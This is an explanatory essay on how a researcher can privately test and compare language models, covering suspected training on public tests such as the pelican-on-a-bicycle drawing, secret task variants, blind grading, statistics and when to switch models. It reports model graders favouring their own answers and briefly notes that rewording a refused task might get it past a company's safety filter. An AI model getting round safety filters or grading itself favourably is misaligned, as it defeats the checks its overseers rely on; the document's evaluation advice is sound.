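Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that the labs would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles. If those drawings were much worse, he would know the lab had trained for the pelican. He wrote that even the best models' pelicans still looked "laughably awful", so any such training wasn't working. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also denied that the company trained for SVG art.

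In April 2026, Willison preferred the pelican from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, to the one from Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.7. This made him slightly suspicious, so he asked both models for a flamingo on a unicycle, a prompt he had been keeping secret. He still didn't think Qwen's developer was cheating. But after publishing the flamingo test he could no longer use it as a secret test, and he described this as "burning" it.

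### Castillo's test of the pelican

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) made the same check much more systematically in July. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. Seven models each drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 drawings for about $80. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together, each from 1 to 5. Each drawing's score was the average of its three ratings.

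Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, and bicycles ranked fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. The low ranking alone doesn't rule out special training, because a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard and a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat.

Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that can separate several influences on a score. It estimated how hard each combination was for the average model, then whether each model did better than expected on pelicans, on bicycles and on the two together. No model had a statistically significant advantage on the two together. GLM-5.2 came closest, at 0.35 points above expectation, but an effect at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight.

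One of the 21 estimates passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Gemini 3.5 Flash drew bicycles 0.27 points better than expected. But with 21 estimates, about one should pass by chance, so this is weak evidence of special training.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect because its estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. Training on pelicans could have raised a model's score by half a point without the test detecting it. All the scores also came from one model, and Castillo didn't check whether it would rate the same drawing consistently. A consistent bias toward one developer's style would have raised that developer's scores on all 48 combinations, so it wouldn't affect the result. Random errors in the ratings would make a real effect harder to find.

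The regression also compares each model with the average of the seven, so if all seven developers had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles, the combination would only have looked easier. The combination's low rank makes this less likely, but we don't know how badly the models would have drawn it without that training.

Castillo also points out that the test can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, since that would improve all 48 combinations together. Castillo says Google openly does this kind of training. The improvement is real for someone who needs SVG drawings, and misleading only if they use the pelican to judge a model's other abilities.

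If a new model improves greatly on our alignment researcher's private tasks for finding planted bugs but not on those for checking summaries of papers, she has a reason to use it for code. She shouldn't assume that it has become better at criticising arguments. It therefore helps to look at the results for each type of task separately, and to choose types that match the work.

### Keeping unpublished variants

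Anyone who wants to publish a task can keep some variants secret and use them as Willison used his flamingo. The variants should test the same skill with different content, because *LeakScale* showed that rewording the published task isn't enough. For example, if the published task is to find a false statement in a paper's summary, a variant should use a different paper and a different false statement.

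Before publishing any of the versions, the owner runs them all on current models to check that they are about equally hard. She then publishes one. When a new model arrives, she runs them all on it and compares the improvements. If the new model does much better on the published version but no better on the others, its developer may have trained on the published one, deliberately or not.

This takes more work than keeping a single secret task. The owner has to write several versions of every task she publishes and replace any variant she later reveals. She also needs several tasks or repeated attempts, because one pass and one failure could easily be chance. A very large gap is easier to recognise, as in a check cited by Truong and colleagues, where GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

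### What secrecy costs

Other people can't check whether secret tasks are sensible, whether the grading is fair or whether the owner has an interest in the result. Bansal and Maini raise these problems about companies that run private leaderboards. Their main example is Scale AI, which ranked models while selling training data to their developers, including OpenAI and Cohere. Such a company could design a test that suits its clients.

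Bansal and Maini also argue that a private evaluator can be unintentionally biased. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer the same 10,000 instructions, then trained one new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude each judged the two new models' responses to 805 questions. Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. The test questions hadn't leaked, so the difference came from the judges' preferences. The experiment used AI models to represent human experts, so it doesn't measure how large the bias would be with people.

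Conflicts of interest matter less for a personal test set, because someone choosing a model for her own work has little reason to skew the results in an AI company's favor. But if she publishes her ranking, readers will want to know whether any of the companies behind the models employs her or gives her free access.

Bias in grading still matters, although some of it is legitimate. If she likes short answers, her test should favour a model that gives them. But if she wrote her reference answers with Claude's help, grading against them may favour Claude for reasons unrelated to her needs. She can avoid this by writing the answers herself or using solutions from before she had AI help.

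She also loses the help of people who would notice mistakes. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks and their tests, but a private set may have only one reader. A trusted colleague can check a few tasks, as long as he doesn't paste them into his own chat account.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers secret but publishing the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Someone who uses her test only to choose a model for herself doesn't need to publish anything. If she wants others to take her ranking seriously, she can say how many tasks of each type she has, who or what grades them, and whether she has ties to the companies that make the models. She can also publish tasks she has retired because every model passes them, so readers can judge the quality of her questions without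 seeing the ones she still uses.

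## Running the comparison and choosing a model

Our alignment researcher now has 20 private tasks, and a company has released a new model. She needs to run the tasks on her usual model as well, even if she has seen it attempt them before. In 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major releases in his newsletter, collected users' reactions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One user said it had found good issues in designs by the previous version, Opus 4.7, but admitted they hadn't really asked 4.7 for the same critique, so 4.7 might have found those issues too.

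### Running both models

She should run the two models on the same day, with the same prompts, files and tools. Companies can update a model without changing its name, so last month's results may not apply to the model she would get today. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends using a fixed version of the model, or noting that the company doesn't offer one.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, also has to match. On a coding benchmark Mowshowitz quotes, Opus 4.8 scored 63 out of 100 at "extra-high" effort and 42 at "high". Another user found that Opus 4.8 behaved differently when it could draw on earlier chats, so every attempt should start in a fresh chat with memory off.

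Using the same harness for both models isolates the difference between them. But if she would use one model in Claude Code and the other in OpenAI's Codex, she should test each there. She will then be comparing two products, and the better result may come more from the software than from the model.

Each model should also attempt every task several times, because the result of a single attempt can depend partly on luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on about 37% of the tasks. A stronger agent was more consistent but still had mixed results on 27%.

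Some developer accounts let the user lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each piece of text, but this doesn't replace repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied at a temperature of zero, and in one harness DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour.

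Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of solving a task ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. By his formula, three attempts per task shrink the typical error in the score by about a quarter. Even unlimited attempts would shrink it by only 42%, because the choice of tasks also involves luck. Trying sixty tasks once each would work as well as making unlimited attempts at twenty.

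Running 20 tasks three times on each of two models produces 120 answers. If that is too many to grade, she can run everything once and then repeat only the split tasks, always on both models. She might count a task as passed when a model succeeds in at least two of three attempts. Each task then gives one result per model, so she doesn't treat 60 attempts as 60 different tasks.

She should also record what each answer cost and how long it took. In *The Ed-o-meter*, Yau (2026) ran 17 models once each on 28 everyday tasks, and eight tied at 96%. Of those eight, Claude Haiku 4.5 typically took 0.9 seconds to start answering, while DeepSeek V4 Pro typically took 40 seconds.

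The scoring rules also need to cover refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused five of Yau's tasks and scored 79%, but it would have scored about 96% if he had left those tasks out. A refusal is a failure for someone who needs an answer. Recording refusals separately is still useful, because rewording the task might get it past the company's safety filter. Our researcher's tasks about deceptive models could easily trigger such a filter.

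### Hiding the names before grading

A model's reputation can influence how good its answers seem. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), participants chose between two chatbots, one with a three-star performance rating and one with five stars. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw an energy label, those who picked the three-star chatbot were less satisfied and rated its quality lower than those who picked the five-star one. Participants chose their own chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

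Expectations seem to influence objective measures less than they influence ratings. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers falsely told some participants that an AI system was adapting to them. Belief in the system raised people's ratings of performance, but the researchers found no significant effect on error rates.

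She can hide the names by following the procedure in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). She removes anything that identifies the model, gives the answers neutral labels, shuffles them and stores the key separately. A short program can do most of this. She may still recognise the style of the model she uses every day, so hiding the names works least well for that model and is most useful for new ones.

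Names can influence model graders too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels raised Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's from 11% to 51%. But hiding the names doesn't stop a model from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models graded answers to 200 medical questions and favoured their own slightly more when the names were hidden.

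### Whether 14 passes are better than 11

Suppose the old model passes 11 of the 20 tasks and the new one passes 14, as follows.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 9 | 2 |
| **Old model fails** | 5 | 4 |

Another 20 tasks from her work would have given somewhat different scores. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true pass rates that plausibly fit the result she got. If the old model's true rate were 40%, she would expect 8 passes, with a typical error of √(20 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 2.2. The model's 11 passes are 1.4 typical errors away, within the usual limit of 1.96, so 40% is plausible. At 30%, she would expect 6 passes, and 11 would be 2.4 typical errors away, so she rules out 30%. The plausible rates run from about 34% to 74% for the old model and from 48% to 85% for the new one.

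Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the textbook formula for error bars works badly on small tests. If a model passes all 20 tasks, it gives an error of zero, as though the model could never fail. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Her two intervals overlap heavily, but they don't account for both models having attempted the same tasks. The 13 tasks on which the models agree don't help to separate them. On the seven split tasks, the new model won five and the old model two. The sign test calculates how often two equally good models would produce a result at least this uneven. Each split task would then be like a coin toss, and seven coins can land in 128 ways. The new model wins at least five tasks in 29 of those, and the old model does in another 29. The p-value is therefore 58/128, or about 0.45, so a result like this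 would be common even if the models were equally good.

If the new model had won six split tasks and lost none, the p-value would have been 2/64, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten split tasks, it would need to win at least nine to get below the threshold.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends McNemar's mid-p test, a slightly less cautious version of the sign test. It gives a p-value of about 0.29 here, so the conclusion is the same. His software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 tasks. Our researcher has only six or seven tasks of each type, so she should treat a difference within one type as a hint. Arawjo also warns against applying these tests directly to a model grader's scores, because its biases can create false differences even when it agrees closely with people.

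Twenty tasks can reveal only large differences, so a p-value of 0.45 doesn't show that the models are equally good. If the new model really were 15 percentage points better, and a larger set of tasks split in the same proportions as these 20, she would need about 120 tasks for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. She would need more if several tasks used the same paper or script. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this overlap tripled the standard error.

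When choosing for herself, she may care more about which model is probably better. Bowyer and colleagues note that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model is better than another. A simple version starts by assuming that every possible share of split-task wins is equally likely. After five wins and two losses, it gives about an 86% probability that the new model would win more than half of future split tasks. This is weak evidence for a published claim but may be enough for someone who can easily switch back.

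### Why saved failures flatter a new model

Suppose her old model solves each of 20 hard tasks 30% of the time, and she saved each task after seeing the model fail it once, so her notes show no passes. A new model that is exactly as good will pass about six, which looks like real progress. If it passes six, comparing it with her notes gives six tasks that only the new model passed and none that only the old model passed, for a p-value of 0.03. Yet an equally good model would pass at least six tasks 58% of the time.

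The remedy is to rerun the old model, since it should also pass about six. This removes the effect of bad luck on the day she saved each task, but not the bias of building the set only from one model's failures.

The same thing can happen without a list of past failures. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding system on five tasks, and one led by an average of 0.054 points, entirely because of a 0.3-point lead on one task. The other configuration had had an unusually bad run on that task. When she ran each configuration three more times, they tied on it and the average lead fell to 0.0035.

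Willison would like AI companies to publish prompts that fail on their old model and succeed on the new one. These examples would be useful if the companies also reported how often each model succeeded, since anyone can find a few such prompts by running two equally good models enough times. Similarly, if a user tries five new models and picks the top scorer, its lead may be partly luck, so the user should run it on some fresh tasks before trusting that lead.

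### What people notice in ordinary work

Using a model for real work provides more evidence than 20 tasks, but people are poor at interpreting it. Willison kept the same pace when his weekend preview of Opus 4.5 expired and he went back to Sonnet 4.5. Both models may have been good enough for that project, or the remaining work may have been easier. His own reading and decisions may also have limited his pace. If that weekend was typical of his work, he had little reason to pay for Opus, which cost two-thirds more per word.

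People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. METR considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

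In February 2026, METR (2026) no longer found the slowdown. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no change. The real gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

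These studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't show how badly people judge the difference between two models. They are still a good reason to time the work with a clock. Our researcher can also repeat tasks to reduce the effect of luck, hide model names to reduce the effect of reputation, and use a written pass rule to help her resist fluent wrong answers. But she may still be unable to tell a good answer from a better one.

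In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Sean Goedecke says he thinks this problem will grow. He recalls a very negative mood when GPT-5 came out, yet three months later he preferred its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, for long programming tasks. He tests models by giving them the problem he is working on while he tries to solve it himself. This takes time because he can't judge an answer without understanding the problem. He also argues that people stop noticing improvement once a model surpasses them. He would lose to a chess engine from the early 1980s, so a modern engine with twice the rating would seem no better to him.

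In the chess example, someone who loses to every engine can still compare them by having them play each other and counting the wins. Similarly, our researcher can check whether a model found the bug she planted, even if she could never have found it herself. Her tasks about criticising arguments are harder to check, because a model that makes a deeper criticism than her reference answer gets no extra credit, and she may not realise that it is deeper.

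### How researchers choose

Researchers often choose models much less formally than this. Itzhak and colleagues needed models to extract and label examples of vibe-testing, and they report in a footnote that they chose GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by vibe-testing. They checked the extracted examples by hand, which limited the harm a poor choice could do. In MIT CSAIL's *Ask CSAIL*, Professor Srini Devadas says that his students use Claude Code, which "from what I hear" is substantially better than the alternatives. His colleague Michael Cafarella uses it for prototypes but hasn't succeeded with code he really cares about.

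Alignment researchers have published few accounts of how they choose models. One wrote in *LLMs for Alignment Research* in 2024 that models were useful for programming, because they would eventually fix bad code if he kept pointing out the problems, but that he got "garbage" when he tried to discuss technical safety work. Models have improved a lot since then, so his experience doesn't show what they can do now, but it is a good reason to test code and arguments separately.

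Harvard Agentic Science (2026), a guide for physicists, recommends choosing a model for the task at hand rather than looking for a single best one, and reports that most researchers end up using two or three platforms. The choice can also depend on the software available for using a model. Willison (2026) noted in July that Gemini had dropped off Ethan Mollick's list of recommended AI systems because Google had no established rival to agent products such as Codex. Mowshowitz quotes Dan Shipper, the head of Every, who called Opus 4.8 his favourite of the leading models but still used GPT-5.5 every day because he preferred Codex. Shipper's colleague Mike Taylor, as we saw, found a smaller model good enough for much of his work.

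Mowshowitz combines dozens of benchmarks with the developer's own report on the model and many user reactions. He looks for a consistent pattern, and warns that people "draw global conclusions from local data". Opus 4.8 improved on most of the benchmarks that Anthropic reported, but did worse than Opus 4.7 at running a simulated vending-machine business, where it fell for scam suppliers thirty times as often. Someone who had tried only that test would have thought the new model was worse overall. Our researcher's 20 tasks are also local data, so they can help her choose a model for her own work but can't show which model is better in general.

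### When to switch

The researcher should write down her decision rule before she sees the results. Jarmak recommends deciding in advance on the smallest difference that would change the decision. For example, she might switch if the new model passes at least two more of the 20 tasks, still passes the easy ones, and has acceptable cost and speed.

How much evidence she needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the two models cost the same and she can switch back in a minute, a lead of five split tasks to two is enough. If switching means signing a year's contract or rebuilding her lab's software, she should wait for a result closer to six to none.

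Keeping both models makes sense if each does better on a different type of task and still does when she repeats the tasks. She might also keep an expensive model for hard problems and use a cheap one for routine requests. But even if the cheap model passes 20 out of 20 routine tasks, it could still fail about one request in six, so she should use it where she would notice a mistake.

If the choice is expensive and the result is unclear, she needs more tasks. She should decide how many before she starts, because if she stops as soon as the new model pulls ahead, its lead may just be luck. One convenient method is to send every fifth real request to both models for a month and grade the answers with the models' names hidden. If the new model's gain is below her threshold and it has no other advantage, she can stay with the old one until the next release.

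The new model passed 14 tasks and the old one passed 11, so if their prices were equal, she would make the new model her default and keep access to the old one. She would also look closely at the two tasks that only the old model passed, and use the old model for similar work if the new one keeps failing them.
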